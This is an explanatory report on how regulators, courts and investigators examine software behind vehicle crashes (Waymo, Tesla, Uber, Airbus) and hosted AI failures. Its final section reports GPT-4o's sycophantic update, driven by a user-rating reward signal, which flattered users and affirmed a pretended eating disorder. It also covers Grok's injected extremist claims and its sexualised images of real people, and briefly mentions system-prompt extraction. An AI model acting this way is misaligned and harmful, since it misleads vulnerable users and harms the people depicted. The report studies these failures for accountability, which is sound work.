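Comparing Waymo's repeat violations with those of human drivers is difficult without knowing how many school buses each encounters. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the Austin ISD police, told Fox 7 Austin that about 98% of those ticketed for passing a bus in the first semester did not receive a second ticket. But Waymo receives the tickets for every car it owns, and its fleet presumably meets far more school buses than one commuter does. Pickford still has a point about learning. The same software drives all the cars, so the company could use one violation to correct the whole fleet, yet the violations continued for months.

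#### Better detection

In Austin, the method of detecting violations stayed much the same. All 519 buses had cameras before the school year began, a contractor filtered the footage, and the district's police decided which clips showed a violation. Officers who knew that Waymo was in the news may have looked harder at borderline clips, but this is very unlikely to have changed the count much.

Detection probably improved a good deal in school districts without such cameras. These districts depend on bus drivers to report violations, and Austin's drivers had not reported 19 violations to the police. Once NHTSA opened its investigation, Waymo had to give the agency every allegation it knew of. A violation that nobody would have recorded in September 2025 could therefore have been recorded the following spring, and more complete records make a fix look less effective than it was.

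### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA states in its summary of the query that most of the incidents it had identified occurred after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. In Austin, however, 19 of the 25 violations occurred before that date.

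Much of the difference may come from the longer period counted after the fix. If NHTSA's count ran from the start of the school year in August 2025 until the query opened, it covered about 13 school weeks before the fix and about 36 after it. At a constant rate, 73% of the incidents would fall after the fix. The weekly rate could have dropped by more than 60% and most incidents would still have come after the fix. Waymo was also expanding. In late February 2026 alone, it began service in San Antonio, Dallas and Houston, The Texas Tribune reported. A majority of incidents after the fix is therefore consistent both with a fix that failed completely and with one that prevented most violations.

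NHTSA's totals would narrow the range, but the agency treats them as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The public figures also differ. The NHTSA table that Bot Mutiny read lists eight citations from Austin, while the Reuters article in Claims Journal gives 19 violations, a number that was a year old by then.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March". *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports the same claim. If true, it suggests that the cars improved, because at the earlier rate of about one violation every two school weeks, such a long period without one would be very unlikely, even allowing for the summer holidays. But a citation requires a camera or a witness, and a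 police force willing to issue it. NHTSA was counting incidents, including passing a bus whose stop arm was only starting to extend. The claim also concerns cars that had received months of further updates, so NHTSA cannot use it to determine whether the November remedy was adequate.

Waymo and NHTSA may also differ on what the remedy was meant to fix. Waymo's recall report describes a narrow fault, in which the software gave too much weight to getting out of the way. NHTSA describes the recall as addressing the risk of driving past a stopped school bus, whatever the reason. If most of the later incidents resemble the one on 12 January, Waymo would be right that its fix worked, even though the danger NHTSA describes remained. NHTSA intends to identify the causes of the later incidents and could then press for a new or wider recall. It still listed the query as open in late November 2026.

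### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA had faced a similar question over Tesla's December 2023 recall of about two million cars, which strengthened Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention. In April 2024 it closed its long investigation of Autopilot. It had analysed 467 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. It opened a recall query at the same time because updated cars had continued to crash and its first tests of them had raised concerns. By early May it had counted 20 crashes of updated cars.

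Twenty crashes in under five months do not show that the remedy failed, because two million cars cover an enormous distance in that time and stricter reminders could never have prevented every crash. The count would be more informative if it were reported with the miles driven on Autopilot before and after the update.

Mileage would not have been enough, however, because the updated cars were not all alike. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part. Two cars with the same software version could therefore differ in the feature meant to prevent the crash, and only a record of their settings would show the difference. Tesla had also released updates outside the recall that seemed to address the same concerns, so a later fall in crashes might be due to them. NHTSA wanted to know why Tesla had left them out of the recall.

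### Tesla's reduced-visibility inquiry

NHTSA has even less information in an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021. As part of that change, it sent existing cars an over-the-air update with a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust is blinding the cameras and warn the driver. On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD was in a fatal crash in poor visibility. Tesla reported the crash under NHTSA's standing order seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the detection system the next day.

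These dates come from NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation. They suggest, but do not prove, that the crash prompted the update. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2024, nearly four months after Tesla started changing the system. The investigation eventually covered about 2.4 million cars and nine crashes.

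Nine crashes are too few for a useful comparison of rates, so Tesla instead assessed what its update would have done in each case. It concluded that the update, if installed, may have affected three of the nine. Companies can make such estimates by running a crash again in simulation. "May have affected" is a weak claim, since it could mean that the driver would have received an earlier warning and crashed anyway. Even if the update would have prevented all three crashes, the other six would apparently have happened as before. This kind of estimate also doesn't show whether the update causes new crashes, because it starts from crashes of cars that did not have it.

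A count of crashes before and after the update would include new crashes of that kind, but it requires knowing when each car received the update. In March 2026, almost two years after Tesla began work on the improved detector, NHTSA wrote that it did not know when Tesla had deployed "the update" or which vehicles had it, so it could not sort crashed cars by whether they had the new software. "The update" could mean either the improved detector or direct photon counting, a technique that Tesla said in April 2025 had eliminated the problem of glare, because NHTSA had just mentioned both.

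NHTSA could not be sure of the number of crashes. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this may have caused under-reporting in parts of the period. If Tesla's labelling improved over time, crashes would seem to become more common even as the software got better.

NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. On 2 July 2026 it sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), many of them meant to reconstruct the missing history:

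- For each crash, Tesla has to give the FSD version and the firmware, and state whether the car had photon counting and a newer detector called Vision Failsafe Ranker.
- For photon counting, it has to list the FSD and hardware versions in which the technique is active, with deployment dates.
- For every change related to the alleged defect, it has to name the versions before and after, and give the expected and actual reduction in the crash rate. It also has to say whether it will file a recall and, if not, why.
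- For the fleet, it has to give monthly mileage since July 2024, divided by vehicle model and by driving mode, such as FSD, Autopilot or manual driving.

The mileage would provide the denominator missing in Austin, but only a rough one. NHTSA did not ask Tesla to break down the miles by software version or visibility. If half the cars received a release in the middle of a month, the agency would have to estimate how many miles each version covered. Cars may also drive more in fog and low sun in winter, so a release that went out in spring could look safer than it was. The figures also start seven months after the fatal crash, so that request provides no baseline for the software running at the time.

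Some of NHTSA's other questions concern updates that may have made the system worse. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the warning that FSD was degraded from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asks why. It also asks about every update since April 2023 that reduced false alarms and unnecessary braking in poor visibility. A detector that raises fewer false alarms may also miss more real hazards, so NHTSA asks what trade-offs Tesla observed. Recording a single date for "the fix" would leave out these changes, since a car could receive a better detector and a less noticeable warning in the same year.

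NHTSA asked Tesla for test results, internal messages, videos and logs, with answers due on 12 August 2026. It did not ask for a copy of any earlier software release, nor had it done so in its 2021 letter about the emergency-light update.

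## Crash investigations and lawsuits over vehicle software

NHTSA's questions to Tesla concerned millions of cars, but an investigator of a single crash has only one to examine. That car may still contain the software that was running at the time of the crash and a record of what that software did. Switching the car on carelessly can erase both, and the manufacturer may hold the only other copy.

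### Where the records are

A modern car stores evidence in several computers and sends some of it to the manufacturer.

| Location | What it may hold | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | A few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around an impact | Investigators with the retrieval equipment |
| Infotainment unit | Build number, routes, paired phones, records of doors and gears | Forensic examiners, for models that their tools support |
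| Driving computer | The driving software, camera images, what the system detected and planned | The manufacturer, and outside experts with difficulty |
| Manufacturer's servers | Uploaded crash data, records of updates | The manufacturer, and others by request or court order |

An event data recorder saves data when it senses a crash or a similar event, such as hitting an obstacle in the road. In a Model 3, it is part of the module that controls the airbags and seat belts, and Tesla's *Model 3 Event Data Recorder Retrieval Guide* explains how to read it. Investigators can sometimes answer the main question from evidence of what the driver did, without examining the software. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot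 In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. But if the automation was driving, a record of speed and braking shows only that the car failed to stop, and investigators need data from the driving computer to learn why.

Even the version of the software a car was running can be uncertain. Forensic examiners look for a build number in the infotainment unit, but the driving computer may have separate software. The manufacturer's records may also be wrong. *A Distributed ‘Black Box’ Audit Trail Design Specification* (2020) points out that some repair tools update only one module, and that an over-the-air update may not confirm that it installed successfully. The installation logs that China requires for recalls would remove some of this uncertainty.

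Examiners can extract the data by plugging into the diagnostic port, copying a storage device or removing a memory chip from its board, which can be slow and irreversible. They then have to interpret signals in formats that the manufacturer has not published, so they may need its help even when the police already hold the car. *The Role of Vehicles in Digital Forensic Investigations* (Mayer, 2026) attributes much of this difficulty to the fact that carmakers collect the data for diagnostics, safety and warranty claims rather than for investigators.

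### Keeping a wreck off the network

*Best Practices for Vehicle Infotainment and Telematics Systems* (2024), by SWGDE, an American working group on digital evidence, gives the most detailed advice on cutting a wrecked car off from its networks. The steps it recommends to examiners include disconnecting the battery, antennas or cellular modem and removing SIM cards.

The order of the steps matters because a car's computers draw power even when the ignition is off, and opening a door can wake them. For most cars and trucks, SWGDE recommends this sequence:

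1. Turn the car off, get out with all the key fobs, and put them in a container that blocks radio signals.
2. Close all the doors, then open the driver's door for five seconds.
3. Close it and wait about two minutes for the computers to shut down.
4. Disconnect the battery.

SWGDE designed these steps to protect stored data, but they also prevent updates, because a car without power can't install one. Keeping the car unpowered for months in a storage yard is harder. Envista Forensics' *Vehicle Evidence Field Guide* warns against letting towing or storage staff jump-start the car or mechanics run diagnostic scans.

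However, Mayer notes that isolating the car can stop a recording in progress or prevent investigators from collecting data through the manufacturer's servers. If the car has not finished uploading its crash data, cutting the connection may leave the only copy in a damaged computer.

Mayer expresses the choice of what to collect as an optimisation problem. The investigator picks the sources with the greatest expected information about the incident, weighted by priority, within limits on safety risk and legal cost. Two further limits are relevant to updates:

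Δstate(*s*, *a*) ≤ ε and *t*(*a*) ≤ *t*max(*v*)

The method of collection *a* must not change the source *s* by more than a tolerable amount ε, and collection must finish before the evidence disappears. How soon that happens depends on the evidence's volatility *v*. Mayer does not expect anyone to calculate an optimum, and for a connected car the investigator may not even know the deadline, because the manufacturer decides when to send the next update.

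### The Tempe crash on newer software

The NTSB had unusually good data when it investigated a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, because the developer, Uber's self-driving unit, supplied it. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that the unit had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It lists Uber's inadequate safety practices among the contributing factors.

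The car was running version 2018.071.3p1, as were the other Volvos in Uber's test fleet. From Uber's data, investigators reconstructed what the software did in the last six seconds:

- **5.6 seconds before impact:** Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle.
- **5.2 to 2.7 seconds:** Using lidar, a laser sensor, the software switched between "vehicle" and "other". At each switch it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing.
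- **2.6 seconds:** It classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would travel along the next lane.
- **1.2 seconds:** It recognised that a collision was imminent, then held back from braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because the system sometimes saw hazards that did not exist.
- **0.2 seconds:** It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at about 39 mph.

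The NTSB could explain most of this without running the old software. The log contained the classification and predicted path at each step, and investigators knew the rules that connected them, such as the rule for discarding earlier positions. But they could not tell from the log why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. They also could not check the classifications independently. Volvo's modules had recorded 8 to 15 seconds around the impact, which confirmed Uber's data on the car's motion but contained nothing about what Uber's software had detected or how it had classified it.

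Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and changed the software before resuming tests in December. When NTSB investigators asked what difference the changes would have made, Uber simulated the crash using a software version from September 2018. It reported that the new software would have correctly classified the pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before that impact and avoided her.

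A rough calculation helps show which changes mattered. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second, so it was about 80 metres away four seconds before impact. Stopping in that distance required a deceleration of 20² / (2 × 80), or 2.5 m/s², and the old software could brake at up to 7 m/s². If the software had recognised her at 80 metres, it could have stopped the car under its old braking rules, so the improvement must have come mainly from recognising her and predicting her path.

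It is still unclear which change improved the recognition. The changes the NTSB describes let the software keep an object's earlier positions, consider that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk, and brake harder and sooner in an emergency. None of them clearly explains why the updated software would classify her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the September version also included "other changes", which the board does not list.

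The simulated run on the new software, if accurate, is good evidence that the car's sensors had captured enough information to avoid the crash, but it shows little about the fault in the old version. To find that fault, Uber could have replayed the crash on version 2018.071.3p1 and then added one change at a time. The NTSB gives a result only for the September version.

The simulation also does not show that Uber could have safely used the newer software in Tempe, because software that brakes for everything would have avoided this crash too. Uber told investigators that false alarms had not increased after it removed the one-second delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, and the Tempe car had been travelling at about 44 mph.

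Volvo ran simulations of its own emergency braking, which Uber's system had switched off while driving the car. It tried 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Unlike Uber's single result, these simulations show how much the outcome depends on her movements, but they assume that Volvo's sensors worked perfectly. Both companies had an interest in the products they were testing, and each had a representative in the three-person group that investigated the automation for the NTSB.

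This cooperation gives the board data that it might otherwise struggle to obtain or interpret, such as Waymo's records in Austin. But the board investigates to prevent accidents, and federal law bars its accident reports from being used in lawsuits for damages, so injured people who sue have to get the evidence in other ways.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

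In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, Insurance Journal reported. Tesla's appeal was still pending in July 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia had asked the appeals court to throw out the award or at least cut its $200 million in punitive damages.

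#### The missing snapshot

After the crash, the car packed camera images, sensor readings and other data into a single file, which Tesla calls a snapshot, and uploaded it. The upload took about three minutes, according to Electrek (2025), which draws on the trial transcript but is openly hostile to Tesla's conduct in the case. Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post article by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports testimony that this was standard practice. The data in a deleted file usually stays in a computer's storage until new data overwrites it.

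The plaintiffs started asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla searched its servers under the identifiers of the driving computer and the trip, found no snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot, along with evidence that the car had sent it to Tesla. In its *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), which describes these events, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida found that Tesla had possessed the data all along. Tesla admitted this but said it had made an honest mistake.

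A hacker known as greentheonly found the file within minutes, working from a forensic copy of the driving computer's storage. Any mistake would have damaged only the copy.

#### The risk of an update

The snapshot was at risk at least once before that. About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the media unit and the driving computer to a Tesla service centre. The technician said he had never switched on the driving computer. Tesla later acknowledged that it had transmitted data during the visit, and withdrew the technician's account. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, said that switching on the computer starts automatic processes in the storage that held the snapshot, and that these can include a software update.

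A second danger arose in 2024, when Tesla proposed switching on the driving computer to see what it contained. As greentheonly remembers it, Tesla also suggested updating the computer. The hacker objected, and the two sides eventually agreed on terms for extracting the data. An update could have destroyed the snapshot, but these accounts do not establish that one ran, and the snapshot survived.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of steering the police away from the snapshot, deliberately trying to delete it from its servers, and trying to overwrite the copy in the car. A software engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's database. Judge Bloom did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had intentionally failed to produce the data, but she ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving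 it.

At trial, both sides relied on the recovered data. In a video made from it, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, it would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending, while Tesla argued that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching. Neither argument required rerunning the 2019 software, because the two sides disputed what the car should have done with the information it had.

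According to Thadani and Siddiqui, greentheonly says Tesla has tightened access to crash data so much that the same recovery would be impossible after a crash today. If so, future plaintiffs would depend on Tesla's search of its own servers, which failed in this case.

### The Airbus reversion

The Florida police kept the driving computer for more than five years, which preserved the evidence much as the federal rule on aircraft wreckage is meant to. But in aviation, a manufacturer may also have to change the software on other aircraft before investigators finish.

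On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising between Cancún and Newark pitched down without a command from its pilots. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice by the French investigation agency BEA, reports that the autopilot corrected the dive after four or five seconds, and that the dive probably began while control was switching between two of the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which help control pitch and roll. The aircraft diverted to Tampa, and 22 people had minor injuries. By 5 November, JetBlue had replaced the faulty computer and returned the aircraft to service, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025).

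On 28 November Airbus told airlines to replace ELAC software L104 with an earlier version, L103+. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes Airbus as saying that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran L104. European and American regulators made the change compulsory the same day. Airbus soon reported that fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the change, according to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

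The NTSB is more cautious than Airbus, describing the software design only as a possible contributing factor that Airbus had identified in a preliminary assessment. Airlines removed the suspect version from almost the whole fleet before investigators had determined the cause, as carmakers do with over-the-air updates.

But the public record of the change was much better than for most car updates. The instructions specified which version to remove and which to install, and regulators required the change on a fixed date, so an investigator who wants to test L104 knows what to ask for. NHTSA didn't have this information about Tesla's visibility detector.

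Airlines could go back to the earlier software version, L103+, only because Airbus still had it and regulators were willing to accept it. A carmaker that archives its releases could likewise withdraw a faulty update without waiting for its engineers to write a fix.

Such an archive would also help the A320 investigators. To test Airbus's explanation, engineers need to run L104 on the same type of computer and introduce errors that imitate the effects of radiation. Investigators can't learn much by counting incidents before and after the reversion, because this kind of dive was so rare under L104 that several years without one under L103+ would prove little.

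### Lost evidence and later fixes

Two federal court rules affect whether a company patches its software after an accident and whether it keeps the old version. They apply to lawsuits over cars and chatbots alike.

#### Sanctions for lost data

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic information that a party should have kept because of a current or foreseeable lawsuit. As the court explained in *Woods v. Scissons* (2021), a judge can act only if the information is lost, the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and further requests for evidence can't restore or replace it.

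If the loss of evidence harms the other side's case, the judge can order measures to remedy the harm, but no more than necessary. Harsher penalties require proof that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. The judge may then presume that the evidence was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the case without a trial, as the court in *Mkrtchyan v. Sacramento County et al* set out.

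Judges sometimes impose the harshest penalty, terminating sanctions. Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) describes a trade-secrets case in which a California judge imposed them on AllRide, a self-driving start-up that had failed to preserve electronic evidence. In Benavides, the experts recovered the snapshot, so the data was not lost as Rule 37(e) defines it. The plaintiffs asked for a default judgment under another part of Rule 37, which covers disobeying court orders. Severe sanctions under that part usually also require wilfulness or bad faith.

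Under this rule, a manufacturer can patch its fleet if it keeps a copy of the old release, because the copy can replace what the patch overwrites. The copy would not include the crashed car's own data, so the manufacturer has good reason to exclude that car from the next update. A company that receives an automatic upload within minutes of a fatal crash could exclude the car before the police finish at the scene.

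However, the incentive to keep the old version is weaker than it looks. If a company loses it through carelessness, a court can order only measures to repair the harm, and a plaintiff who has never seen it will struggle to show how much the loss matters. Rule 37(e) also does not stop a company from deleting old releases on a regular schedule before a lawsuit is foreseeable. EU law is stricter with companies that fail to disclose evidence.

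Juries may penalize a party even when the rule does not. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the snapshot probably had a "significant impact on the verdict", even though the judge had not found intent. Tesla called the dispute irrelevant when it asked for a new trial.

#### The bar on using a later fix

Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't prove negligence or a defect with evidence of a measure taken after an injury that would have made the injury less likely. The plaintiff can use that evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes this. The rule's main purpose is to let companies fix dangerous products without creating evidence against themselves.

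Uber's September software is an example of such a measure. In a lawsuit over the Tempe crash, the rule would generally have prevented a plaintiff from using the new version to prove that the old one was defective. If Uber had claimed that no software could have recognised the pedestrian in time, the plaintiff could have used the simulation to respond.

The rule may also cover recalls. The Benavides court remarked that a Tesla recall report was likely a "subsequent remedial measure", but said in its *Order Denying Motion to Strike* that it had not ruled on whether the plaintiffs could use the report as evidence.

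This protection encourages patching, but it does not apply to NHTSA, which can still cite an update when it asks why a company filed no recall. It also covers only measures taken after the injury in question. If a company patches some of its cars after one crash and an unpatched car then crashes, the second victim can use the patch as evidence that the company knew of the danger. A company that has begun releasing a fix therefore has a strong legal reason to finish quickly.

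Rule 407 also makes the old version more important to plaintiffs. They generally can't use the patch to prove a defect, so they have to rely on the old software and its records. The company has those, and until it can foresee a lawsuit, neither court rule requires it to keep them.

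## Case reports of failures in hosted AI models

Police in Florida kept a crashed Tesla's driving computer for five years, and experts later recovered data from it that Tesla said it did not have. After a harmful conversation with a hosted model, by contrast, users can keep only the transcript, because the weights, prompts and filters that produced it are on the provider's servers. Most of what the public knows about such failures therefore comes from the companies' own reports, which range from a few sentences on social media to long accounts with dates and percentages.

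### GPT-4o's flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model praised almost anything. When a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes another user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, which ChatGPT supplied. Researchers call this tendency to flatter users and agree with them, even when they are wrong or at risk, sycophancy.

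In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said little more than that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model handled memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

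Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had put too much emphasis on conversations users liked. Even with a copy of the faulty model's weights, someone would have to train new versions of the model, leaving out a different change each time, to find out which account is right. That requires OpenAI's data and a great deal of computing.

Before the release, OpenAI ran standard tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and the results looked good. A small share of users tried the new version and liked it. The safety tests mostly concerned malicious users, and none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and launched it.

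Within two days, complaints and internal data had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The name "GPT-4o" referred to at least three configurations in four days: the new weights with the original prompt, the new weights with the revised prompt, and the restored weights. Two people who asked the same question at the same moment on Monday could have reached different configurations, so a screenshot from that day does not show which one failed.

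On the day OpenAI released the update, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". But OpenAI later admitted that it had not proactively announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little about the changes.

#### The restored version

Published accounts differ on which version OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* dates it to November 2024, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries date it to late March 2025 and report that it was known inside the company as GG. The March date is more likely, since it comes from reporting inside OpenAI. The November date may come from confusing the restored version with the newest dated GPT-4o snapshot that OpenAI offered to developers, which was from that month.

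GG was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG. OpenAI did not want to restore a version older than GG and lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. In its report, the company described the restored GG as having "more balanced responses", which was true only in comparison with the version it had just withdrawn.

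#### What outsiders had

Once the rollback was complete, outsiders could no longer query the faulty version. They had screenshots and some copies of the system prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the updated model into revealing its prompt. Copies that users extracted before Sunday's change contained an instruction to match the user's tone, while later copies contained one to avoid flattery. Nobody outside OpenAI could confirm that the copies were complete or determine how much of the problem the prompt had caused.

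Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) whether the restored ChatGPT was still sycophantic and what a sycophancy test would have shown before the launch. Anyone with an account could investigate the first question, but by the time he asked, only OpenAI could run the test needed to answer the second.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, use GPT-4o as an example of a general problem. They consider a model's public name stable if it refers to the same configuration in every context where people will rely on it, including different dates, regions and account types. They call a safety finding about an unstable name "unbound" because later readers can't recover the system it describes, even if the finding is correct. For example, even if a researcher had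 measured GPT-4o accurately on 20 April, readers using it on 26 April would have been using a different configuration.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers questions publicly on the social network X, so anyone can read and save its replies. On 14 May 2025 it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. The next day xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The company did not name the person or release the altered text, but it promised to publish Grok's system prompts from then on and to review every change to them.

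The published prompts were of limited help in the next incident. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in a series of replies. Many observers blamed a line in the public prompt that told the bot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. On 12 July xAI said instead that an update to code upstream of the model had brought back old instructions, which were active for 16 hours. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human.

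xAI said it had found these lines through ablations, which are experiments that remove one element at a time. This is the test that the engineer in the pharmacy case wanted to run, and xAI could run it within days because it had the old configuration. It also published the lines, so outsiders could put them to a Grok model through the programming interface and see whether the tone changed. They could not reproduce the rest of the system, including the posts it fed to the model. A published prompt is useful evidence only if it contains everything the model received, and readers have to take the company's word for that.

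### Grok's images and the retention order

In late December 2025, X users found that Grok would edit photographs of real people, including children, to undress them or put them in sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety* (Robinson, 2026) notes that the estimate did not assess consent. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the Center's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. On 14 January 2026, X announced limits on editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

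Outsiders could measure the output because so much of it was public. The research group AI Forensics analysed about 50,000 requests to Grok, as Tsimitakis reports in *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore* (2026). But outsiders could not see the system that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version of the model produced the images and which one X used to fix the problem. The January limits may not have involved a new model, since a filter on requests could have had the same effect.

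#### What X had to keep

On 8 January 2026 the European Commission told X to keep all its internal documents and data about Grok for the rest of the year, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. The Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It had not yet opened an investigation into Grok. The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* describes the order as a preventive measure to secure access to the documents.

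The order clearly covers documents, but it is uncertain whether it covers versions of the model. CADE Project's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok* describes the order as covering all data related to Grok, which would ordinarily include weights and prompts. However, the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, explained it as an instruction to a platform to keep its internal documents. Neither description mentions weights, filters or the code around the model. Even on the broadest reading, X would have to store an old version but not keep it in working order.

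The order also extended an earlier, narrower one. EUbusiness reported in January 2025 that X had to preserve documents and information about future changes to its recommender algorithms, which choose the posts users see, between 17 January and 31 December 2025. The Commission announced the extension on 8 January 2026. Unless it had already renewed the earlier order, no retention order applied in the first week of January, when Grok was producing the images in large numbers.

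On 26 January the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok, and whether X sent it a risk assessment before adding features with a critical effect on those risks. The Commission can settle most of this from documents. If X never wrote the assessment, the Commission does not need to rerun Grok to establish a breach. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. The old version of Grok would matter more if X argued that its safeguards had been reasonable and that users had found ways round them, because the Commission could use that version to test how easily the safeguards failed.

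The investigation was still undecided on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle described it as a test of whether the EU can enforce the law. The retention order expires at the end of that month, so the Commission will have to extend it again if it is to last as long as the case. In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its own Grok investigation in October.

#### The American suits

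In January 2026, 35 US state attorneys general wrote to xAI. On 23 November, Oregon and Virginia announced lawsuits against SpaceX, which by then owned both X and the former xAI companies. Robinson explains that Virginia alleges only deception about safeguards, while Oregon also challenges design choices, including the failure to build safeguards. Penalties can reach $25,000 per wilful violation in Oregon and $2,500 in Virginia. A company spokesperson said the company acts against accounts and notifies law enforcement when users try to defeat its safeguards.

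The old software matters less to a claim of deception than to a claim of faulty design. Oregon's complaint quotes a document in which xAI described Grok 4's safeguards against requests for child abuse material. It also cites a 14 January post in which Musk said he knew of "literally zero" nude images of minors produced by Grok. The states can compare such statements with saved images and internal messages. But to show that a particular safeguard was missing or weak on a given day, they would need the configuration from that day or a reliable record of it.

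### Anthropic's infrastructure faults

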